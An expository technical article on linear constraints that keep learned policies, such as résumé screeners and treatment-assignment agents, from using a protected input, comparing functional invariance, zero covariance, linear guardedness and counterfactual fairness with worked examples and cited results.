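# Linear constraints that stop a learned policy from using a protected input, and how they hold up against adversaries

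## What it means for a policy not to use an input

A learned system sometimes has to act without using one of its inputs, as when a résumé screener must not use an applicant's gender. The input may be a personal attribute, a sensor that an outsider could tamper with, or a cue that reveals when the system is being tested. A hard linear constraint can enforce the exclusion by fixing some of the system's weights, or by removing one direction from the numbers it computes with, so that every permitted solution satisfies the constraint exactly. But "not using an input" has several meanings, and a screener can satisfy one while failing another.

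Amazon had this problem with an experimental résumé screener. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the company's models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's" and to graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but people familiar with the project told Dastin that the edits did not rule out other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. One of them said the technology favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés.

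A policy is a learned rule that maps inputs to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The probability of action a is written π(a | x, z), where x is the permitted inputs and z is the protected channel. The protected channel is the input that the policy may not use, or the information that input carries. A screener that decides once per applicant is a classifier, which is a one-step policy. Policies that act over time raise further problems because their actions affect their later inputs. Inside a neural network, each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation, h. A direction is a fixed way of weighting those numbers, and the weighted sum is the representation's component along that direction. Projecting out a direction means subtracting that component. A probe is a small model trained to predict z from h.

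### Four requirements

Functional invariance is the condition that changing z, while x stays fixed, never changes what the policy does:

π(a | x, z) = π(a | x, z′) for every a and x, and for all z and z′.

An auditor can test functional invariance by submitting the same résumé twice with only the gender changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports gender gaps for thirteen language models on paired male and female applications. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often. Ten of the other twelve models significantly favored women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no detectable gap. An average gap can hide violations because differences in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5-turbo favored the man in 1,750 pairs and the woman in 827, so 827 pairs in each direction cancel out in its average. Functional invariance rules out all 2,577 differences, apart from any caused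 by random sampling of the model's answers.

Zero covariance is a property of a population, not of a single applicant. If f is the policy's output, such as a score, and z is the protected input, the condition is Cov(f, z) = E[fz] − E[f]E[z] = 0. If z takes two values, this holds exactly when both groups have the same average score.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) defines a representation h as linearly guarded with respect to z if no linear predictor of z from h achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including squared and logistic loss. The paper's eraser, also called LEACE, is a fixed transformation that produces this property. The paper proves that h is linearly guarded if and only if its mean is the same for every value of z, which is equivalent to zero covariance between z and every component of h. Equal means are sufficient because, if points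 are grouped by their value of z and the loss is convex, replacing every point with its group's mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the group means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output everywhere, so it cannot do better than the best constant guess. Guardedness is always relative to a family of predictors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) explicitly defines it as the inability of a specific family of classifiers to predict the concept.

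Full statistical independence requires the output to have the same distribution, not just the same average, for every value of z. Fairness researchers call this demographic parity. A designer can also require the representation to be independent of z.

Independence is the strongest of the three statistical conditions. If h is independent of z, then h is linearly guarded, and every function of h alone is independent of z. If h is only linearly guarded, every linear score computed from h has zero covariance with z, but nonlinear functions of h may still depend on z. Zero covariance of a single score is weaker still, because other directions in h may carry information about z. The reverse implications do not hold in general, but zero covariance does imply independence when the output and z each take only two values. Functional invariance neither implies any of these conditions nor follows from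 them. A functionally invariant policy's output is independent of z if the permitted inputs x are independent of z, but they rarely are.

### A proxy that matches z 90% of the time

Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a permitted input x equal z 90% of the time, whichever value z takes, and −z otherwise. Then x is a proxy for z. A policy that copies x is functionally invariant, because z does not appear in it, but its action matches z 90% of the time. Both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so the correlation between the action and z is E[xz] = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) identifies this weakness in "fairness through unawareness", the rule that an algorithm is fair so long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes.

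Conversely, a score can use z and still have zero covariance with it. The score f = x − 0.8z has covariance 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with z. When z = +1 the score is 0.2 or −1.8, and when z = −1 it is −0.2 or 1.8. Both groups average zero, so f, treated as a one-number representation, is linearly guarded. But each of the four values occurs with only one value of z, so anyone who sees the score can work out z with certainty. A screener that accepts every applicant with a positive score also reproduces x, so its decisions again match z 90% of the time. Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to statistical parity for linear classifiers, but parity in that theorem means equal average scores, and acceptance rates can still differ once a cut-off is applied.

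*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when group means are equal, a linear score can rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. In the example, f has an AUROC of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for z, while an optimal logistic probe fitted on the same distribution returns a constant and has an AUROC of 0.5.

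Even full independence does not guarantee functional invariance. The policy a = xz outputs +1 whenever the proxy x agrees with z, which happens 90% of the time in each group, so its action is independent of z. But flipping z while holding x fixed always flips the action.

In this example, only a constant policy satisfies both functional invariance and zero covariance. Any output that depends only on this x has the form α + βx, and its covariance with z is 0.8β, so zero covariance forces β = 0.

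Kusner and colleagues illustrate why this choice matters with an insurer that predicts accidents from car color. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while one racial group prefers red cars without driving any more aggressively. A price based on color alone doesn't use race, but it overcharges that group. A linear regression on both color and race subtracts the part of color that race explains, and so amounts to a regression on aggressive driving. Their criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires that the prediction would have been the same had the person's race been different, along with everything race causes. Veitch and colleagues (2021) formalize a related condition for predictors in general in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Such criteria rest on assumptions about what causes what, whereas functional invariance requires only the ability to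 edit one input. A correction that reads z may be what a designer needs to treat groups alike, but it is useless if the reason for excluding z is that an attacker may control it.

### Encoding and reliance

A network encodes z if a probe can decode z from its activations, and it relies on z if its output depends on z. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to the résumé screener, which may represent the applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. In the simplest case, the representation has two coordinates, one for qualifications and one for gender, and the score equals the first. A probe recovers gender perfectly, but changing the gender coordinate does not change the score. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general result that a variable can be decodable from a representation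 even when intervening on that variable leaves the classifier's prediction unchanged.

What counts as encoded in an input depends on the model used to extract it. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) used 709,000 real résumés and matched men and women on experience, education and skills. After they removed names, gendered words and hobbies, a classifier based on word counts still identified gender with an AUROC of 0.75. A transformer, which can also detect meaning and style, reached 0.82 on the same text.

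The traces can be very small. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from identical profiles in which only the name varied, then deleted the names and neutralized gendered word forms. A classifier could still distinguish résumés written under men's names from those written under women's names, with an AUROC of 0.900 for ChatGPT, 0.915 for Gemini and 0.754 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. Much of the signal came from one formally neutral word, *Fachkraft* (specialist), which the models used more often under women's names. Leininger and colleagues caution that recoverable gender is not direct evidence of discriminatory hiring. It is a precondition for such discrimination, but a given screener may or may not rely on the signal.

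Researchers test whether a model uses information by intervening on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Probes and interventions can disagree. In the language model that *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined, a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but the attribute had no causal effect on the output until near layer 36. This result comes from one model and 28 base conversations, so it shows that the gap can occur but not how common it is. In a study of hiring decisions, intervening did change behavior. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports differences in interview rates of up to 12% between groups, which fell below 2.5% once the researchers neutralized directions correlated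 with race and gender. The drop is evidence that the models had relied on those directions, but it does not show whether another reader, such as a probe, could still recover the attributes.

There is some disagreement over what "use" requires. Belrose and colleagues call the notion vague, but assume that a model uses a concept only if its outputs carry significant information about that concept. If "use" means reliance, the policy a = xz is a counterexample, because it needs z for every decision but its output carries no information about z.

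### Hard constraints and penalties

A hard constraint excludes every solution that violates the requirement. A penalty adds a cost for violation to the training objective, and training then trades that cost against everything else. Suppose that past hiring decisions simply followed z, and that a designer fits the score w₁x + w₂z to them by least squares, using the same x and z as above. The constraint w₂ = 0 removes z from the score. A squared penalty λw₂² gives w₂ = 0.36 / (0.36 + λ) instead, where 0.36 is the variance in z that x leaves unexplained. At λ = 1 the weight is about 0.26, at λ = 10 about 0.035, and at no finite λ is it zero. A penalty on the absolute value of w₂ does reach zero, but only once λ is at least 0.72, a threshold the designer would not normally know in advance. (With w₂ at zero, the best fit is 0.8x, which is the proxy again.)

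That example is convex, meaning roughly that the objective has a single valley. Neural network training is not convex, so a fixed penalty can miss the constrained solution. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this by minimizing cos θ between 0 and π/2 subject to sin θ ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, which has the solution θ = arcsin ε. If c·sin θ is added to the objective as a penalty, no value of c gives that solution. For every c below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. For every c above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary and is where the original objective is largest. They also object that penalties weaken accountability, because a team can relax a zero-gap fairness requirement by lowering a coefficient, and the change looks like routine tuning.

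Fel and colleagues train with penalties on how strongly a concept's direction influences the output, and note that a penalty with a finite coefficient may not enforce the constraint exactly.

The condition w₂ = 0 depends only on the function, so it holds for every input, including those absent from training. Zero covariance and linear guardedness depend on both the function and a population, and in practice a designer computes them from a sample. He and colleagues note that LEACE's guarantee holds on the data used to fit it but not necessarily on unseen data. Anyone who can influence the sample can therefore influence the constraint.

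### Four sources of pressure

The requirement a designer needs depends on what might defeat it. Functional invariance protects a robot from someone who controls only the excluded sensor, but not from someone who reads the robot's internal representation. He et al. describe an attacker with no interest in any policy's decisions, a hospital that receives processed embeddings of chest X-rays (representations shared in place of the images) and uses records of its own patients to infer which other patients had a chest tube.

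| Source of pressure | What it knows | What it can change | What it wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader of the representation | The processed representations, and the true z for some of them | Its own decoding model, linear or nonlinear | To infer z for the remaining cases |
| The training process | The training loss and its gradients in the current network | Every weight that the designer has not frozen | Nothing; its updates tend to lower the loss |
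| A controller of inputs | Up to the full policy and its constraint | The observations it controls, which may include permitted inputs x | To bring about an action of its choosing |
| A poisoner of data | Up to the full procedure that computes the constraint | Some of the examples or labels that the procedure uses | To make the constraint miss z, or damage the policy's useful behavior |

An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows the constraint and chooses the attack accordingly. The training process has no intent and counts as an adversary only because of its effect. If information about z would still lower the loss, gradient updates can strengthen any route to that information that the constraint leaves open. Fel and colleagues call this circumvention rather than the more common "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to conceal.

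## Linear constraints on a policy's weights and outputs

The simplest hard constraint removes the protected input z where it enters the policy. Suppose a policy computes the score f = w·x + kz + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the permitted inputs, k is the weight on z, and b is a constant. Setting k = 0 makes the score functionally invariant to z. If z can vary while x stays fixed, only k = 0 works, because changing z by some amount changes the score by k times that amount.

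The same constraint works in a neural network. The first layer computes Wx + Kz + b, where W and K are tables of weights, and later layers receive only its output. If K is zero, the network does not use z, however complicated the later layers are. The designer has to hold K at zero throughout training, because a gradient update will usually change a weight that is only initialized to zero. The zeros must also come before any step that mixes the inputs. Some networks, for example, divide every input by their joint standard deviation, so z alters the rescaled values of x before it reaches the zeroed weights. The designer must also zero the weights on any input computed from z, such as z multiplied by years of experience.

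An auditor can check this constraint by reading the weights, without any data on z. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) offers a softer version, in which the user chooses how much effect sensitive attributes may have and the size of a squared penalty controls that effect. Setting the weight on z to zero leaves proxies for z in place, so limiting their influence requires a constraint on w.

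### Equal average scores

Let u be the average of x in one group minus its average in the other. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the difference between the two groups' average scores is w·u, and the constant b cancels. Requiring w·u = 0, also written ⟨w,u⟩ = 0, makes the average scores equal. Then w is at right angles to u, so the boundary between accepted and rejected applicants is parallel to the line joining the two group averages.

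If u is nonzero, this equation leaves d − 1 free dimensions for the weights on the d permitted inputs. The earlier example had one permitted input, so d − 1 was zero and only a constant policy satisfied both functional invariance and zero covariance. A policy with more permitted inputs can satisfy both and still be useful.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, compute u only from positively labelled examples, such as applicants who were qualified. They aim for equal opportunity, which requires that qualified members of each group have the same chance of acceptance. The rest of the algebra is unchanged.

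Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, start instead from the covariance between z and an applicant's signed distance from the decision boundary. For a linear classifier they write it, over N training examples, as

(1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) w·xᵢ,

where z̄ is the average of z. The weights do not depend on i, so they come out of the sum, leaving w·s with s = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) xᵢ. The covariance is therefore linear in w too. If z is 0 or 1 and a share p of the examples has z = 1, then s = p(1 − p)u, so zero covariance and equal average scores are the same constraint. The covariance form also covers a numerical z such as age, where there are no two groups to compare. It is weaker there, because an average score that rises until middle age and then falls can have zero covariance with age.

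Zafar and colleagues cared about the ratio between two groups' acceptance rates, which should be at least 80% under a guideline used by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. This ratio is hard to optimize because it is not a convex function of the weights, so they bounded the covariance instead. That bound is convex and adds only two linear inequalities, −c ≤ w·s ≤ c. Setting the tolerance c to zero gives the equality w·s = 0. Their classifiers need z during training but not when making decisions, so they combine both constraints described so far, with no weight on z and w orthogonal to u.

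For more than two groups, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Oneto and Chiappa, 2020) collects the differences between group averages as the columns of a matrix A and requires Aᵀw = 0. With m groups, this gives at most m − 1 independent equations, each of which removes one dimension from the space of permitted weights. If the columns of A span the whole input space, all the weights must be zero.

### Enforcing the equality

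Take w = (2, 1, 3) and u = (1, 2, 0). The gap between average scores is 2×1 + 1×2 + 3×0 = 4. Euclidean projection removes the component of w along u:

w′ = w − (w·u / u·u) u = (2, 1, 3) − (4/5)(1, 2, 0) = (1.2, −0.6, 3).

The new gap is 1.2×1 − 0.6×2 = 0. No permitted vector is closer to w, because the shortest path from a point to a plane meets the plane at a right angle, and here that path runs along u. The path's length is 0.8 × √5, or about 1.79.

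The second weight has changed sign. If the second input is years of experience, the new score counts experience against applicants, because this offsets the advantage that the first input gives the same group. The first term has a gap of 1.2 between the groups and the second has a gap of −1.2, so both terms still track group membership and the constraint only makes them cancel. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) therefore treats having no proxies inside a model as a stricter requirement than equal group averages.

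Designers can enforce the equality during training in three ways. One is to write w = Nv, where the columns of N form a basis of the permitted subspace, and then train v without constraints. For this u, the columns can be (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which gives w = (2v₁, −v₁, v₂). These weights satisfy the constraint for every v, and v = (0.6, 3) gives the projected weights above.

Another way is to train w as usual and project it after each update. If the loss is convex and the steps are suitably small, this converges to the permitted weights with the lowest loss. The designer should project the weights, not just the gradient, because optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight separately, which can give a permitted step a component along u.

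For least squares there is also a closed form. Let ŵ be the unconstrained solution, and let H be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which for simplicity have mean zero. Moving from ŵ to w raises the mean squared error by (w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ). At the constrained minimum, the gradient of this quantity must point along u, so w − ŵ is a multiple of H⁻¹u. Choosing the multiple that closes the gap gives

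w* = ŵ − (u·ŵ / u·H⁻¹u) H⁻¹u.

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) analytically derived linear regression models under similar constraints, including constraints on the mean outcome, to control the effect of attributes such as gender or the batch a data point came from.

The closed form shows why the permitted weights nearest to the original ones are not usually the best. Suppose the unconstrained least-squares solution is (2, 1, 3), and the three inputs are uncorrelated with variances 1, 4 and 1. If H⁻¹u = (1, 0.5, 0), then w* is (0, 0, 3), which adds 1×2² + 4×1² = 8 to the mean squared error. The Euclidean projection is closer to the original weights (1.79 away instead of 2.24) but adds 1×0.8² + 4×1.6² = 10.88. Euclidean distance counts a one-unit change in any weight equally, but changing the weight on a high-variance input alters the predictions more. The Euclidean projection also depends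 on units, so measuring experience in months rather than years can change the resulting policy. The two solutions agree whenever H⁻¹u is parallel to u, as it is when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

### The same constraint as a change of inputs

Donini and colleagues show that a designer can move the constraint out of training altogether. They solve w·u = 0 for one weight, wᵢ, choosing the i for which uᵢ is largest in absolute value, and substitute the result into the score. What remains is an ordinary linear score on d − 1 new inputs,

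x̃ⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ (uⱼ / uᵢ), for every j other than i.

(The 2018 paper prints the ratio upside down at this step; Oneto and Chiappa give it as above.)

In the numerical example, i = 2 and the new inputs are x₁ − x₂/2 and x₃. The groups differ by 1 on x₁, 2 on x₂ and 0 on x₃, so they do not differ on either new input. Every linear score on these inputs therefore has a gap of zero. Weights of 1.2 and 3 give 1.2x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 3x₃, which is the projected policy again.

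This version lets a designer use any software that fits linear models, without changing the training algorithm. Donini and colleagues use it with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero. But the guarantee holds only for linear scores, and a nonlinear model trained on the transformed inputs can find differences between the groups that the averages do not show. The transformed inputs allow exactly the same set of scores as the constraint, but if training penalizes large weights, it may choose a different score from that set, because a penalty on the d − 1 remaining weights is not the same as a penalty on w. A matrix N with perpendicular columns of length 1 avoids this, because w and v then have the same length.

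A nonlinear classifier can satisfy the constraint if it is linear in some larger set of features. Kernel methods, which include many support vector machines, implicitly map x to features φ(x) and fit a linear score w·φ(x). Donini and colleagues require w to be orthogonal to the difference between the groups' averages of φ(x). The decision boundary can then curve in the original inputs, but the constraint still controls only the groups' average scores.

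Oneto and Chiappa apply the condition one step earlier, to a linear layer that several tasks share. They choose the layer so that its outputs have the same average for every group on each training task, so any linear score computed from those outputs has no gap between group averages on those tasks. They also bound the gap the layer leaves on new tasks drawn from the same source, and this bound approaches the average gap on the training tasks as the number of tasks grows. The erasers that other researchers fit to hidden layers extend this idea to already trained networks.

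### From average scores to decisions

Most policies compare a score with a threshold, and groups with equal average scores can still pass it at different rates. Suppose the scores in both groups are normally distributed with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. A threshold of 1 accepts 15.9% of the first group and 30.9% of the second. A threshold of 0 accepts 50% of each, and a threshold of −1 accepts 84.1% of the first and 69.1% of the second. The same weights can therefore favor either group, depending on how selective the employer is.

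Large scores cause a similar problem. Suppose that nine members of a group score −1 and one scores 9, while in another group five score −1 and five score 1. Both averages are zero, but a threshold of zero accepts 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) identifies such points, far from the decision boundary, as a general weakness of covariance constraints, and cites an earlier experiment in which adding one extreme point shifted the boundary dramatically. (This sensitivity also gives an opening to anyone who can add data.)

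*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) explains that the linear constraints used by Donini's and Zafar's groups replace a yes-or-no indicator of acceptance with the score itself. This weakens the constraints because an applicant who clears the threshold by a wide margin counts for more than one who barely clears it, although both are accepted. Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined many of these relaxed constraints and concluded that a model can satisfy one and still be "surprisingly unfair".

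Donini and colleagues bound how far acceptance rates can differ between groups under the constraint. They average sign(f) − f over each group, where sign(f) is 1 for an accepted applicant and −1 for a rejected one, and call half the sum of the absolute values of these averages Δ. The gap in acceptance rates is at most Δ plus the constrained gap, which they define as half the gap in average scores. In the example with ten members per group, the averages are −0.8 and 0, so Δ is 0.4, which equals the difference between 50% and 10%. A designer can compute Δ on the training data to tell whether equal averages are a good stand-in for equal decisions there, but the linear constraint does not keep Δ small.

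Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the link between covariance and acceptance rates is "only empirically observed". In their experiments on income and bank-marketing data, tighter covariance limits brought the training-set rates closer together. Equal acceptance rates do not always imply a covariance near zero, even in a large sample, although Zafar and colleagues claim that they do. If one group scores −1 or 1 equally often and the other scores −1 or 3 equally often, a threshold of zero accepts half of each group, but their average scores are 0 and 1, so the covariance is not zero.

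Matching the variances of the scores as well as their means would fix the normal example, since the mean and variance determine a normal distribution. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) calls the constraint on averages "fairly weak" and proposes adding one on the groups' covariance matrices, Σ₊ and Σ₋. But the variance of a score, wᵀΣw, is quadratic in w. The weights that satisfy wᵀ(Σ₊ − Σ₋)w = 0 do not generally form a subspace, so no basis N describes them and the problem is no longer convex. Equality at every threshold requires the score to be independent of z, which Oneto and Chiappa call strong demographic parity. They describe a method that achieves this by adjusting each group's scores differently after training. The method needs the applicant's group as an input, so it gives up functional invariance.

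### From fitted data to new data

The equation w·u = 0 holds exactly for the u that the designer computed. If u comes from a sample, it differs slightly from the population's difference in averages, so the constrained score still has a gap between the groups' averages in the population. For scores with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the sampling error in this gap is typically about 0.14 with 100 people per group and 0.014 with 10,000. Setting an input's weight to zero does not introduce this error.

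Donini and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gap in new data exceeds the chosen tolerance by no more than an error term. For suitably bounded linear classifiers, this term shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of positively labelled examples in each group, so small groups contribute most of the error. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment with race, the category "Other" made up 0.8% of the data, and its acceptance rate did not fully converge with those of the other groups. The bound assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. A policy can violate this assumption by changing who applies or what it later observes.

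The bound applies to the quantity the designer constrains, so for a linear constraint it covers average scores but not decisions. In practice both sources of error appear together. Donini and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on five public datasets with the tolerance set to zero. They then measured the remaining gap between the groups' true positive rates, the share of positively labelled people in each group whom the classifier accepts. Each cell below gives accuracy and then the gap, both on test data.

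| Dataset | Unconstrained, z excluded | Constrained, z excluded | Constrained, z included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.75, gap 0.11 | 0.75, gap 0.05 | 0.79, gap 0.04 |
| COMPAS | 0.73, gap 0.13 | 0.73, gap 0.07 | 0.76, gap 0.04 |
| Adult | 0.78, gap 0.10 | 0.75, gap 0.01 | 0.77, gap 0.01 |
| German | 0.71, gap 0.16 | 0.69, gap 0.06 | 0.69, gap 0.05 |
| Drug | 0.79, gap 0.25 | 0.79, gap 0.10 | 0.79, gap 0.05 |

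The constraint cut the gap by roughly half or more on every dataset and lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, but it did not eliminate the gap on any dataset. Some of the gaps are uncertain, with standard deviations of up to 0.06 across repeated runs. The researchers also chose the constrained models' settings partly for a small gap, which gave those models an advantage. That explains little of the improvement, because the gaps were still between 0.09 and 0.25 when the researchers chose settings the same way without the constraint.

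The last column matters most for a designer who wants to exclude z. Giving the constrained model access to z shrank the gap or left it unchanged, and accuracy never fell. This is possible because w·u = 0 does not require a zero weight on z when z is an input. The model can use a nonzero weight on z to cancel group differences in the other inputs, as the score x − 0.8z did in the earlier example. A designer who excludes z for fear of tampering loses that correction.

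*Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) treats a constraint as satisfied with a certain frequency. On the Adult income dataset, that frequency varied more when the target was equal false positive rates. The paper attributes this variation to the imbalance of labels and of men and women in the data.

### Constraints built into a network's outputs

Other linear constraints apply to each output of a network rather than to an average over people. Suppose a policy's output y must satisfy Cy = d for every input, where C is a fixed matrix and d a fixed vector. The designer can let the network produce an unrestricted vector g and set y = y₀ + Ng, where y₀ is any one solution and every column of N satisfies CN = 0. This is the same device as w = Nv, applied to outputs instead of weights. Alternatively, if the rows of C are independent, a final layer can project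 g onto the permitted set:

y = g − Cᵀ(CCᵀ)⁻¹(Cg − d).

Either way, the constraint holds whatever the earlier weights are, and it needs no sample. Similarly, the softmax layer at the end of many classifiers turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that sum to 1.

A constraint on outputs does not restrict which inputs the network uses. Suppose a drone has two motors whose thrusts must total 10. If the network outputs one number t and the drone sets its motors to 5 + t and 5 − t, the total is always 10. If t equals the protected input z, the policy obeys the constraint but depends only on z.

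Runtime shields have the same limitation. A shield is a small program that runs beside a neural policy and replaces commands it judges unsafe. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) built shields from linear formulas and report that the shields corrected every unsafe command in tests on eight control systems. In their quadcopter example, the shield computes a safe command, −0.48η − 1.29ω, from the craft's attitude angle η and angular velocity ω. If the network's command differs from the safe command by more than 0.59, the shield sends the safe command instead. When η and ω are both zero, the safe command is zero, so the network can send any command between −0.59 and 0.59, and it may base that choice on a sensor that the designer wanted it to ignore. The shield limits how far the sensor can move the command,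 which may be enough for safety, but it does not make the policy invariant to the sensor.

Functional invariance requires a policy to give the same output for (x, z) and (x, z′). Because this condition compares two outputs, a restriction on single outputs can't express it unless the restriction permits only one output. A designer can still make a finished network f(x, z) invariant by always feeding in the same value of z or by averaging f over all values of z with fixed weights. The result then depends only on x, but it may no longer be useful. For the earlier policy a = xz, fixing z at +1 gives a = x, which copies the proxy, and averaging over z = +1 and z = −1 with equal weights gives a = 0 for everyone.

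## Information that returns through other inputs and later states

A zero weight on z stops a policy from reading z, but z may still influence the inputs that the policy does read. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in an automated program for patients who take opioids for pain. Each week a policy chooses a short automated call, a longer automated call or a live call from a counselor. Suppose it sees the patient's weekly pain score but not the patient's ethnicity, z. In a causal graph, an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Here z can reach the policy's decisions along several paths:

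- z → this week's score → this week's call
- z → this week's score → next week's score → next week's call
- z → this week's score → this week's call → next week's score → next week's call

The designer has removed only the arrow that ran straight from z to the call.

The shortest path goes through an ordinary proxy. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that Hispanic American patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. A policy could therefore underestimate their pain and withhold the more expensive live calls. Through the longer paths, z would still influence later weeks even if it affected nobody's score after the first week, because the first score and the first call would already depend on it.

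Decisions made before the policy took over can also reveal z. If the counselors who previously ran the program knew z and gave live calls to only one group, the record of past calls identifies z exactly.

A policy with memory can also combine weak proxies. If one weekly score indicates z correctly 90% of the time, and the errors in different weeks are independent given z, the majority of three scores is right 97.2% of the time and the majority of five 99.1%.

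### Counterfactual fairness over time

Zhang and colleagues apply counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues' criterion from the car-insurance example, to every decision in a sequence. Their definition, which they take from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, starts from the patient's history up to time t. From that history they infer the exogenous variables, which are the influences on the patient that the model does not explain, such as how severe the pain really is. They then ask what the patient's states would have been under another value z′, with the same exogenous variables and the same past actions. If Aₜ(z′) is the action that the policy would choose in that case, the policy is counterfactually fair when

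P(Aₜ(z′) = a) = P(Aₜ(z) = a) for every action a, every alternative z′ and every time t.

If the counselors who used to run the program chose calls by ethnicity, the effects of those calls on later pain scores do not count as unfairness in the new policy's decisions, because past actions are held fixed.

To enforce the definition, the researchers convert each state before passing it to the policy. Suppose a patient in group A reports a pain score of 4, which is the 75th percentile for group A, and the 75th percentile for group B is 6. The policy receives the pair (4, 6). A patient in group B who reports 6 produces the same pair, so the policy has to treat the two patients alike. In later weeks, the method computes the patient's percentile among patients in the same group who had the same previous score and call. It then finds the score at that percentile in the other group, given the same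 call and the score the patient would have had there the week before. It also replaces each reward with an average over the groups, weighted by group size. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the converted data, and if the conversion is exact, every policy it could learn is counterfactually fair.

The conversion assumes that a single exogenous variable drives each part of the state, and always in the same direction. If cold weather raised pain scores in one group and lowered them in the other, patients at the same percentile would no longer be comparable. The conversion also requires z when the policy is in use, to select the right group's percentiles. Relabelling a patient with a score of 4 from group A to group B changes the pair and possibly the call, so the complete system is not functionally invariant.

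Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they could compute what would have happened under another z, and measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would have changed. In one experiment they evaluated each policy on 10,000 simulated individuals over 20 steps. A policy that saw everything, including z, earned the most reward. A random policy was perfectly fair but made poor decisions. A policy using the converted states was less unfair than one that simply omitted z, but it also earned less reward. With training data from 1,000 individuals, 3.8% of the decisions based on converted states would have changed.

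The researchers plotted the other policies' results in that experiment but did not print the values. They printed values for simulators fitted to the opioid program, with 11 decisions per patient, and to a study that sent health notifications to medical interns, with 25 decisions per intern. Each cell below gives unfairness, then reward, again for 10,000 simulated people.

| Simulator and attribute | Sees everything | Omits the attribute | Converted states | Random |
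|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid program, education | 0.280, 39.038 | 0.168, 39.038 | 0.109, 38.995 | 0, 38.738 |
| Opioid program, ethnicity | 0.288, 39.763 | 0.083, 39.658 | 0.091, 39.606 | 0, 39.237 |
| Opioid program, sex | 0.505, 40.224 | 0.118, 40.197 | 0.099, 40.183 | 0, 39.654 |
| Opioid program, age | 0.575, 39.297 | 0.155, 39.257 | 0.113, 39.213 | 0, 38.922 |
| Medical interns, sex | 0.310, 68.836 | 0.096, 68.844 | 0.039, 68.811 | 0, 68.487 |

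Omitting the attribute z removed between 40% and 77% of the unfairness and lost at most a fifth of the fully informed policy's reward advantage over random choice. But between 8% and 17% of decisions would still have changed if the person's attribute had been different. All of that influence came through other inputs, because a policy without z is functionally invariant to it.

Converting the states reduced unfairness more than omission did in four of the five rows. It did slightly worse for ethnicity, and for both ethnicity and sex the difference was smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when little unfairness is left to remove, errors in estimating the percentiles can outweigh the benefit. In the 20-step experiment they also tried simpler conversions, which were less fair than the full method. They attribute this to the simpler conversions ignoring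 earlier states and actions.

### When an optimal policy responds to a variable

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use the causal graph to derive a rule for deciding in advance which inputs to remove. They say that a policy responds to a variable if changing that variable's value would change the decision in some circumstance, whether or not the policy observes the variable directly. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. They prove that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to it.

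To apply the rule, the designer first deletes the arrow into the decision from any observation that adds no information about the payoff once the decision and the other observations are known. The designer then looks for a path of arrows from z to the decision in the remaining graph. If there is no path, at least one optimal policy ignores z, whatever the numbers in the problem are. If there is a path, then for some numbers every optimal policy responds to z.

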